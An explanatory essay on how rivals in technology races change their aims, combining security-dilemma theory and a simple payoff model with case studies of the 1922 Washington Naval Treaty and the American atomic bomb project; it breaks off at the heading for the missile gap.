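# How governments, companies and the public change their aims in technology races

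## What drives a technology race, and what counts as a change of aim

A technology race is a contest in which rivals speed up their work on a technology because each expects the other to gain from having it first. The rivals may be governments or companies, and the technology may be a battleship, a bomb, an airliner or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A company that hurries only because its customers want the product is not racing in this sense.

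Most of what scholars of international relations have worked out about arms races also applies to technology races, but one common assumption does not. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on bargains between technological rivals, observe that models of arms races tend to assume decreasing returns: when two navies have a hundred ships each, one more ship changes little. In a race to acquire a new technology, the whole gain arrives at once, with the last breakthrough. A nearly finished atomic bomb, for example, has almost no military value, so a rival that has come close has every reason to continue. Stafford and Trager add that whoever deploys a risky new technology keeps the benefit, while accidents can harm everybody.

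People disagree about which contests have this shape. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI does not, because one country's use of a model doesn't reduce what is left for others. They prefer to call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Their argument is reasonable for the models themselves but less convincing for the advantage of being first. If a lead in AI brings military or political power, as Stafford and Trager assume, then countries are competing for something that only one of them can have. So whether there is a race depends partly on what the rivals think the prize is.

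Four kinds of change can slow a race. An actor may revise its estimate of what its rival can do and intends to do. It may come to see racing as more dangerous to itself, whoever wins. Its priorities may shift, so that it cares less about the lead and more about money, health or reputation. Or it may run into a constraint, such as an exhausted budget, a legislature's refusal or an engine that does not work. A shift in priorities is a change of aim in the strict sense. New beliefs about the rival or the danger can make a government stop wanting to win, even though it wants security as much as before. A constraint can slow an actor without changing what it wants.

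### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up racing even when neither wants to win. The standard account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). It starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each must look after itself. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but a navy large enough to protect its own country's shipping can also cut off another country's. Before the First World War, British ministers complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet was indeed directed against Britain, but the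 Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

In a footnote Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 that has the whole problem in miniature. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, was weighing a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, against the chance that Russia would build one. If Britain alone built, it gained a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Russia gained an offensive one. If both built, Britain had spent a good deal of money and stood where it had stood before, which was still much better than letting Russia build alone. Nicholson concluded in favour of the railway. As Jervis points out, he never considered the case in which neither side built anything. (Note also which side's railway counted as defensive.)

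Jervis argues that the strongest force in the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back while its rival went ahead. A state that could survive being cheated can wait, while one that could not will act at the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Advocates argued, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who shared every American aim of the time could still disagree about the programme because they differed on how much harm a Soviet head start would do.

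Officials make matters worse when they do not see the dilemma they are in. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation which took the North Atlantic Treaty to be directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. This reasoning seems sound to the officials who use it. They know that their own arms are defensive and mistakenly assume that the other side knows it too, so they take its objections as a sign of hostile intent. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, notes that a spiral can start even if a rival thinks only that a country may already feel safe, because the rival then sees any further arms as a sign that the country wants more than safety.

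Glaser (2024) gives a recent case in *Fear Factor*, a Foreign Affairs essay for general readers. Under President Obama, the United States moved more forces to East Asia because China's forces were growing. According to Glaser, Chinese leaders thought the American forces already there were ample for their stated purpose, and saw the move as hostile.

### Rivals that seek safety and rivals that seek gain

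Jervis acknowledges that sometimes the rival really is hostile. The British of the 1930s had learned from the First World War how frightened states blunder into conflict, and they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy.

The right response to a rival therefore depends on what it wants. Glaser separates insecure states, which compete because they feel threatened, from "greedy" ones, which want more than they have for its own sake. The usual prescription for a greedy state is to deter it by building up strength and showing resolve, but the same build-up can provoke an insecure state into the aggression it was meant to prevent. Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that he chose the word "greedy" because "expansionist" and "aggressive" blur two reasons for expanding, since a state may seize a province because it covets the province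 or because it wants a buffer. Below, "gain-seeker" means a greedy actor and "safety-seeker" means an insecure one.

Real states seldom seek only safety or only gain. In Foreign Affairs, Glaser suggests that Russia is both greedy and insecure, and that such mixed states are the hardest to deal with because a rival's restraint tempts them and its strength alarms them. Motives can also change, and no leader can bind a successor, so even well-founded trust may not last. A state that seeks safety also begins to act like a gain-seeker when it faces one, because seizing an advantage now makes it safer. Another political scientist, Randall Schweller, goes further and argues that where a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, because other states are right to be afraid. That seems too strong if mixed states are common, but it is a good reason not to attribute every race to misunderstanding.

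### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or show restraint. The numbers below are one rival's payoffs. They are arbitrary, and only their order and spacing matter.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 − d | 2 − d |

Here d is the loss that the actor expects its own racing to add, for instance through an accident with a half-tested system. Let p be the chance, as the actor sees it, that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average. Racing is worth p(5 − d) + (1 − p)(2 − d), which comes to 3p + 2 − d. Restraint pays only if 4p > 3p + 2 − d, that is, if

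p > 2 − d.

When d = 0, restraint pays only if p exceeds 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even an actor that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. If the two expect to meet repeatedly, as Jervis notes, the prospect of future cooperation can hold them back. At d = 1.5, restraint pays once p exceeds one half. At d = 2, it pays whenever p is above zero, and at higher values of d it pays even if the actor is sure that the rival will race.

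Reassurance can therefore change the decision only when d is between 1 and 2. Suppose a diplomatic effort raises p from 0.4 to 0.6. At d = 1.5, racing led restraint by 1.7 to 1.6 before the effort, and restraint leads by 2.4 to 2.3 after it. At d = 0.5, the same effort doesn't change the decision, because racing still leads by 3.3 to 2.4. Between d = 1 and d = 2 the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides like mutual restraint best and only the fear of restraining alone keeps them from it. For rivals of this kind, then, trust can help only if they themselves see the danger as high enough.

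d counts only the harm that an actor's own racing adds. It leaves out the harm from a rival's racing, because the actor suffers that whether or not it races too. A leader may therefore believe that a technology could ruin everyone and still have a d near zero. "Somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be us" is a claim that d is small. To rebut it, a critic has to show that the actor's own racing makes things worse, not just that the technology is dangerous. People try to show this when they argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

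The source of the harm matters as well as its size. Suppose that racing alone is harmless and that disaster threatens only when both race, with an expected loss of 3. Mutual racing is then worth −1, the worst possible result, while racing alone is still worth 5. Jervis describes this shift to a game of Chicken, in which each side tries to make the other swerve. Restraint is still worth 4p, but racing is worth 6p − 1, so restraint is the better choice only if p is below one half. Greater confidence that a rival will hold back now gives an actor more reason to race.

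The table values a lone lead at 5, which makes this actor at least partly a gain-seeker. A safety-seeker might value a lone lead at 3.5, less than mutual restraint. With d = 0, it would restrain whenever p exceeded 0.8, and reassurance could succeed without any new fear of the technology. In this model, a drop from 5 to 3.5 represents a change of priority. Such a change is probably harder to bring about in a technology race than in most arms races, given how much a lead can bring.

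A promise alone may not raise p, because promises are easy to make. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models reassurance as a step risky enough that an untrustworthy actor would not take it. This works if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Jervis lists simpler measures, such as inspection, or dividing one large deal into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm. Making the rival less vulnerable can also help. Around 1960 some American analysts thought that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Knowing how far a rival has got, however, does not always calm a race.

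A bargain can stop a race without changing anyone's aims. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return stays out of the most dangerous line of work. Cash instalments would fail because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the rewards of winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

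A constraint can have the same effect without any bargain. If a legislature adds 1.5 to the cost of racing, the new cost enters the table in the same place as d. The actor then behaves as if it had become afraid, and an outside observer sees restraint in both cases. Jervis observed that when pressing domestic needs make arms more expensive, a state acts as if it were less vulnerable than it is.

### Simple and complex learning

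Scholars of the Cold War faced this difficulty when they asked whether the superpowers had learned anything from forty years of nuclear weapons. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguished two kinds of learning. In simple learning, an actor responds to new information by changing its means but not its aim. In complex learning, the actor sees that its aims conflict with one another or with the facts, and revises them. Nye took the distinction from research on organisations, where Chris Argyris and Donald Schön had called the two kinds "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning.

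Two examples in Nye's notes illustrate the contrast. The US Air Force had doubted that missiles on railway cars would be safe enough if they stayed in garrison, but changed its mind after watching the Soviet Union base its new SS-24 missiles that way. This was simple learning, because the Air Force had found a better way to pursue the same aim. In 1965 the Soviet general Talenskii questioned the purpose of the weapons, concluding that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. But a lieutenant colonel named Rybkin warned that to rule out victory in advance was "moral disarmament", so it would be rash to say what the Soviet Union as a whole had learned that year. Nye found different degrees of learning in different areas, from the destructive power of the weapons to their spread to other countries.

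There is some reason to expect the simple kind to be more common. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), Dan Reiter proposed that states learn mainly from very large events, such as great wars and depressions, and that they draw simple lessons about which policies work. He tested this on the alliances of small powers, which are quite different from technology races. Still, his work suggests that a well-argued report is unlikely to make a government rethink its aims.

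The psychologist Tetlock counted five uses of the word "learning" in work on foreign policy, some of them incompatible. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, reviewed the field and separated a change of belief from a change of policy. One often happens without the other. A government may change course because it has run out of money or because new people have taken office, even though nobody in it has changed their mind. Officials may also change their minds but fail to change the government's policy. Levy counts learning the wrong lessons as an important source of new policy, and British policy towards Hitler is an example.

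When a technology race slows, a change in policy therefore does not prove that beliefs changed. They may have, though, because hardship often makes people rethink. Bar Simon Tov, writing on how conflicts wind down, argues that leaders respond differently to the same painful stalemate because they start from different beliefs. A constraint may come first and lead to a real change of mind.

### How to tell a change of aim from a change of circumstances

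Public statements are poor evidence of a change of aim. Jervis advises a state that wants its rival to cooperate to play down its own gains from cheating and play up its own gains from cooperating. A state that had sincerely changed its aim would say these things, but so would one that still sought gain and wanted its rival to stop first.

Private records are better evidence, because officials writing to one another have less reason to perform for the rival. Nicholson's memorandum, for example, shows which outcomes he weighed and which one he left out. The most useful evidence is a new argument and the date it first appeared. If officials were calling the weapon useless or dangerous before the budget cuts, the cuts do not explain that view, but an argument that appears only afterwards may be an excuse. Private records are also biased, though. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's finding that one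 reason the American government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, was that subordinates were at personal risk if they told the truth. Levy also warns that measuring how people's beliefs fit together is slow and takes a great deal of data.

Actions that involve a sacrifice are harder to fake. By Kydd's reasoning, the sacrifice has to be one that an unchanged actor would refuse to make. Scrapping a working weapon that the generals still want is therefore strong evidence of change, while renouncing one that failed its tests or that nobody could afford is hardly evidence at all. Even a real sacrifice doesn't show which of the four things has changed. A government that gives up a promising programme may have come to trust its rival, to fear the technology, or to want the money for something else.

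The last question is whether restraint persists when circumstances change. If it came from a cost of 1.5 imposed by a legislature, it should end when the legislature relents. If it came from fear of the technology, it should continue after the money returns, but it may well end if engineers make the technology safer. If it rested on trust, it should end once the rival is caught cheating. Because the explanations predict different endings, a historian can look for moments when one condition changed and the others did not. Such moments are rare, and they can mislead in both directions. A treaty or a dismantled laboratory can keep a policy in place long after the belief behind it is gone, and a new leader may restart the race only because he never shared his predecessor's change of mind.

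## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, three of the victors, the United States, Britain and Japan, began competing to build battleships. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in Washington on 6 February 1922 ended that race with most of the ships unfinished. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) collects essays on each country's part in the conference. Two essays, by John Maurer and the Japanese historian Sadao Asada, draw on private letters, diaries and telegrams, so they are a good guide to what the people involved wanted.

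### Three building programmes

Navies of the time measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battle cruisers. In 1916 the US Congress authorised ten new battleships and six battle cruisers to give the country a fleet as strong as any in the world. President Woodrow Wilson wanted the fleet partly to strengthen his position in bargaining with Britain. Japanese naval leaders, who had regarded the United States as a potential enemy since 1907, won approval for an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain still had the largest navy, but the two programmes would soon leave it behind in modern ships. Its prime minister, David Lloyd George, worried that fleets built for a war between Japan and the United States might one day be used against Britain.

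Britain tried restraint first. At the end of the war it cancelled three unfinished ships of the Hood class. Lord Grey, its ambassador in Washington in late 1919, advised that if Britain kept its naval spending moderate the Americans would follow, but they kept building. Kydd's account of reassurance suggests that one reason was that Britain needed to save the money anyway, so its restraint proved little about its intentions. In private Lloyd George said he would pawn his shirt rather than let America dominate the seas. By the winter of 1920–21 his government had reluctantly decided to build as well.

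Naval expansion was expensive for Britain, Japan and the United States. Britain sent Admiral Jellicoe round the world in 1919 to survey the empire's naval needs, and he recommended a Pacific fleet of sixteen capital ships that would cost £14 million a year to run. Japan was entering a recession, and its navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, told a budget committee in February 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. In January 1921 Senator William Borah of Idaho put the cost of finishing the American ships at $640 million, according to a newspaper cable headed *Disarmament*.

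### How the conference came about

Borah did much to make this cost a political problem. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* recounts that Wilson had told senators the only alternative to the League of Nations was a bigger navy and higher taxes. Borah, a leading opponent of the League, set out to show that the country could stay out of it without either. In December 1920 he introduced a resolution under which the United States, Britain and Japan would halve their naval construction for five years. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) described him as tired of talk and wanting action. In March 1921 the Women's World Disarmament Committee held mass meetings in fifteen states. Another cable headed *Disarmament* reported that Borah spoke at the Washington meeting, which urged the new president, Warren Harding, to call an international conference.

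Borah (1921), in *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*, argued that states should disarm before settling their quarrels, because building battleships during negotiations would undermine the talks. Diplomats usually held that the quarrels had to be settled first.

Harding had campaigned for a big navy and at first opposed Borah's proposal. The House majority leader confirmed his opposition on 27 May 1921, according to JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021), a blog post based on newspapers from the time. Congress adopted the proposal anyway, by a large majority. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the vote forced Harding to act. Raza (2022), in a thesis on the conference, adds that the administration wanted to outflank Borah and avoid repeating Wilson's failure to win over the Senate. Harding's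 government also wanted to forestall a Pacific conference that Britain was planning.

By October Harding had reason to make a generous offer at the conference whether or not he wanted a race. He told a friendly journalist that he would talk patiently to the other powers first, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge dined with him and wrote in his diary that the president felt very strongly about building the six battle cruisers. Lodge did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept an American offer of limits. If they refused, though, they would take the blame, and Harding expected that Congress would then pay for the ships.

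### The bargain

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference by naming the ships that each navy should give up. Most informed people had expected a deal that let the Americans finish their programme. Hughes proposed that all three countries scrap the capital ships they were building, along with many older ones, and start no more for ten years. Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, set out the terms ship by ship:

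| Navy | New ships to scrap | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage to scrap | Capital ships to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships rather than 70, probably because some ships on the lists had already been scrapped or existed only on paper. The Americans had spent more than $330 million on their fifteen new ships.

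Hughes proposed a future ratio of 5:5:3 for the three battle fleets, which gave Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage. The Japanese navy had long insisted on 70 per cent. The ten points mattered because both navies had planned for the same war, in which an American fleet crossed the Pacific to attack Japan. Japanese intelligence had gathered that the Americans thought they needed a superiority of at least 1.5 to 1. A Japanese fleet at 70 per cent would have left them slightly short, at about 1.43 to 1, while one at 60 per cent would give them enough, at about 1.67 to 1. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, observed that planners with the same premises and reliable data were bound to reach the same conclusions, and that this was why one side demanded 60 and the other 70. More openness would not have settled the dispute, because neither navy had misunderstood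 the other.

The Americans also knew how far Japan would compromise. Herbert Yardley ran a codebreaking office in New York, the Cipher Bureau, for the State Department and the Army. According to the U.S. Army, his staff broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the various delegations over a few months. Nedved (2023) notes that the Americans learned from these messages that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were asking for. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60 per cent at little risk. But the codebreakers' achievement is easy to exaggerate. By Asada's account, Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that Japan had to accept as soon as he heard Hughes's speech. The Americans also still had to give him something in return.

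Kato Tomosaburo wanted a limit on bases, which he thought more important than the exact ratio, because a fleet without strong bases near Japan could not easily fight there, however large it was. Britain and the United States agreed not to fortify their possessions in the western Pacific further, including Guam and the Philippines, though they could still fortify Singapore and Hawaii. In Jervis's terms, the bargain made attack harder and defence easier. Asada concludes that neither the American nor the Japanese navy could now wage an offensive war across the Pacific. Britain and the United States also gave up little by agreeing, since, as Maurer points out, neither wanted to pay for the bases.

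Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for. In return, the Americans finished two more battleships and Britain built two. The final limits on capital ships were 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

Hughes had wanted the same 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but Britain demanded more cruisers to protect its empire and France would not accept a limit on submarines. The treaty set a separate limit on aircraft carriers. It limited most other warships to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but each country could build as many as it liked. The American proposal left out naval aircraft on the ground that commercial aircraft were too easy to adapt for military use.

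### Whose aims changed

Harding's private remarks suggest that his aim did not change. He told the delegates "we suspect no enemy" only a month after he had promised a journalist a naval race. He faced a constraint, however, because Congress might not pay for the race.

Britain partly changed its priorities. Lloyd George's government gave up its claim to a larger battle fleet than America's, largely because it cared more about economic recovery, and it let its alliance with Japan lapse. But the Admiralty still aimed to have more than twice the American strength in cruisers.

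Kato Tomosaburo is the best candidate for a real change of aim. He had designed the eight-eight fleet, but by 1921 he believed that no fleet could protect a country that lacked the industry to sustain a long war, and that the essence of national defence was to avoid war with America through diplomacy. This looks like what Nye called complex learning. Almost three years before he heard Hughes's offer, Kato had admitted that Japan could not keep up, so he did not invent the argument to excuse a concession. Lack of money seems to have started the change, but it did not determine his conclusion, because a poor country can also build fewer ships and go on planning for war.

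Kato Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from the same American factories. He argued that because the United States could turn its wealth into warships once fighting began, Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime and a decisive battle early in the war. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, people saw him in tears, shouting that as far as he was concerned the war with America had started.

Kato Tomosaburo overruled his subordinates without persuading them. Kato Kanji telegraphed his dissent to the naval staff behind the minister's back, but this had no effect because the minister had already obtained Tokyo's approval through a private channel. Overruling them worked only while he was in charge. He became prime minister in June 1922 and hoped to open the post of navy minister to civilians, but he was already ill with cancer. In February 1923 the general staffs secured a new defence policy that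 named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable "sooner or later". Kato Tomosaburo consented reluctantly and died that August, the month the treaty came into force.

The cuts also made enemies. The 1922 entering class at Japan's naval academy was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Three of the young officers who took part in assassinating the prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes most affected.

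### Cruisers, submarines and the London treaty of 1930

With battleships limited, naval staffs turned to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty had not restricted. Every navy soon wanted cruisers of 10,000 tons, the legal maximum. Japanese planners looked for ways to wear down an American fleet before it arrived, first with large, fast submarines and later with heavy cruisers as well. Kato Kanji, by then commander of the Combined Fleet, tried to make up for the shortage of battleships with relentless night exercises. Four cruisers collided during one of these exercises in August 1927, causing 120 casualties. Kato and his officers had also grown more suspicious of the United States, and took a 1925 cruise by 56 American warships to Australia and New Zealand for a rehearsal of an attack on Japan.

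A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. A year later a Japanese navy committee, most of whose members supported the Washington treaty, judged it "on the whole advantageous" because it tied down two much richer rivals. But the committee also called a ratio of 70 per cent in smaller warships absolutely necessary. The treaty's opponents wanted the same ratio, though they expected war with the United States and the committee's members thought it unlikely.

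In 1930 the three powers met again in London and limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan was allowed tonnage equal to 69.75 per cent of the American total in these ships. In heavy cruisers it got only 60 per cent, but the Americans promised to delay three of theirs, which kept Japan above 70 per cent until 1936. It also got parity in submarines, at 52,700 tons instead of the 78,000 it had asked for. This was close to what the navy wanted, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted it over the objections of the naval staff. But Kato Kanji, who now headed that staff, believed that he had lost at Washington partly because the public was not behind him. This time he appealed to the public openly to make compromise harder, whereas Borah had used public opinion to get negotiations started. Kato Kanji asked a colleague in London for more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression" to stir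 up the public.

Japan's seizure of Manchuria and the Great Depression changed Japanese politics, and the treaty's supporters lost influence. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. After the limits expired, it began building the *Yamato* class, battleships far larger than the treaty had allowed.

### Would the race have stopped anyway?

The arms-control analyst Bruce Berkowitz thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics had already ruled out heavy spending on battleships. He compares arms limits to price controls, which hold prices down for a while without addressing the causes of inflation. Maurer describes this argument in order to dispute it, but the record on cruisers gives it some support. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers the United States could build, yet Congress did not use the country's wealth to outbuild Japan.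 By Kato Kanji's figures, Japan had over 80 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers when the London talks began.

The battleships were different because work on them was already far advanced. Maurer estimates that three of the American battleships could have been ready within about eighteen months. After another year of work, five more battleships and two battle cruisers would probably have been more than half finished. The quarrel over the *Mutsu* showed that governments find it much harder to scrap a ship once it is nearly finished.

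The same tight budgets could have produced a much weaker treaty. The American admirals wanted to complete the 1916 programme under any agreement, Britain expected to build at least eight new ships, and the Japanese navy had studied smaller versions of the eight-eight fleet. Lloyd George had so little hope for the conference that he did not attend.

Harding's plan is, to my mind, the best reason to doubt Berkowitz.

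He expected Congress to provide the money if Britain or Japan turned him down, so the limit on American spending depended partly on the outcome of the conference. Budgets explain why all three governments wanted relief in 1921, but not why they agreed to scrap so much at once. Budgets also do not explain why the treaty ended. If lack of money had been enough to keep Japan in the treaty, the Depression should have kept it there longer.

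The restraint also had drawbacks. The historian Corelli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history" because Britain gave up its alliance with Japan and a chance to rebuild its fleet. Maurer argues that the competition in cruisers was far cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been, and that the mistake came in the 1930s, when Britain and the United States tried to preserve the treaty's limits after Japan had rejected them. In his view, they should have taken Japan's departure as a signal to rearm.

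## The German bomb and the missile gap

At the Washington conference, each navy knew roughly what the others were building. American officials knew far less about their rivals' work when they started the atomic bomb project in the Second World War and when they rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s. Both times, they believed that a hostile dictatorship was ahead of them. Each time, they later learned that the rival program had barely begun, but they continued their own.

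### The race against Germany

In 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, by then in the United States, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. Fearing that Germany would now make a bomb, he worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. According to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*, Einstein noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*.

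The letter's first result was small, although historians often credit it with launching the bomb project. Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, said only that he had convened a board to look into uranium. According to OSTI's *Einstein Letter*, part of a US Energy Department history, Roosevelt gave his first approval because he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have atomic bombs. The Library of Congress (2020) reports that information from Britain in 1940 strengthened the case that a weapon was possible. Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project in 1942 and took 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its height.

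The fear of a German bomb had a basis. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) dates the German uranium programme to April 1939, months before Roosevelt heard from Einstein. When war broke out, the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), by the historian Mark Walker, describes a secret report from that winter by Werner Heisenberg, probably the best theoretical physicist left in Germany. Heisenberg concluded that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any other. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out that a reactor would yield a second such explosive, now called plutonium. Walker concludes that the German physicists knew they were on two paths to a bomb.

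The Germans did not get far with either. On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a group of commanders. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Heisenberg was sceptical and Germany dropped the idea. The physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. The Education Ministry was taking over the research by February, as Physics Today notes, so the army had probably lost interest before the meeting. Small-scale reactor work continued until the end of the war. Physics World has published a claim that German scientists also tested a crude nuclear device, killing several hundred prisoners, but other historians find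 the evidence unconvincing.

Eighteen days after Heisenberg met Speer, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of Roosevelt's wartime science office. Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence reports to support this. He assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had started earlier. He was right about their physics but wrong about their decision, which depended on an overstretched war economy that he could not see. He also wanted faster work on the American bomb, and fear of Germany was a good argument for it.

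### What the Americans knew, and when

By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Its officers could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Field Marshal John Dill, a senior British officer, that a German bomb was unlikely. But he said the evidence was "indirect and negative", and that he could not accept it as final while other possibilities remained.

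Groves had a point, since nobody can prove that a secret factory does not exist. But anyone who reasons this way will keep racing until he has searched the rival's whole country, and the Allies more or less did that. A mission of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, followed the Allied armies through Europe, looking for German laboratories. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, examined papers captured at Strasbourg. Quinn reports that Goudsmit, years later, called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. He was less sure at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had the German scientists and their materials in custody.

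Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had changed his argument well before that. In February 1944 he told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that the country "had been in a serious race" early in the effort. He was now using the German threat to justify money already spent.

### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the only scientist who resigned once Germany was out of the race. He had joined to stop Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he does not claim to have the exact words forty years later. In a recollection reprinted in the biography *Joseph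 Rotblat*, he says he stayed for some months in case the Germans found a shortcut. He learned late in 1944 that they had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat also recorded why his colleagues stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

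Japan gave the government a new purpose for the bomb, since the scientists had set out to deter a German one and Japan had none. IEER's *Always the Target* quotes Rotblat as saying that the scientists never had any idea of using the bomb against Japan. But officials had considered it by June 1943, when Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

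The money already spent also made the project hard to stop. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who oversaw the war economy, warned Roosevelt that it had cost almost two billion dollars with no assurance of success, and that failure would bring relentless criticism. Cancelling it would have brought the same criticism.

Secrecy kept doubts from spreading. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that its main charges were invented, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who shared his doubts never learned that those doubts were why he left.

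The United States also acted on the view of the Soviets that Groves had expressed at dinner. Quinn describes how, soon after the fighting ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due and took away a large stock of radium to keep the Soviets from getting it.

The strongest protests came from Compton's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Its members argued that an American monopoly could not last, and that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. In July some seventy scientists signed a petition, drafted by Szilárd, asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. They feared that in an arms race every city would be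 in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The petition never reached Truman. After the bombings many scientists formed groups that later became the Federation of American Scientists, according to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*.

According to the Nuclear Museum, by 1945 Szilárd feared an American bomb instead of a German one. The project had changed more than his views had. He had supported a deterrent against Hitler, but the bomb was now meant for use on a country that had no comparable weapon. The government learned that Germany was not racing, but this removed only one of its reasons to build. In the payoff example above, an actor that sees little danger in its own racing does best when its rival holds back.

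### The missile gap

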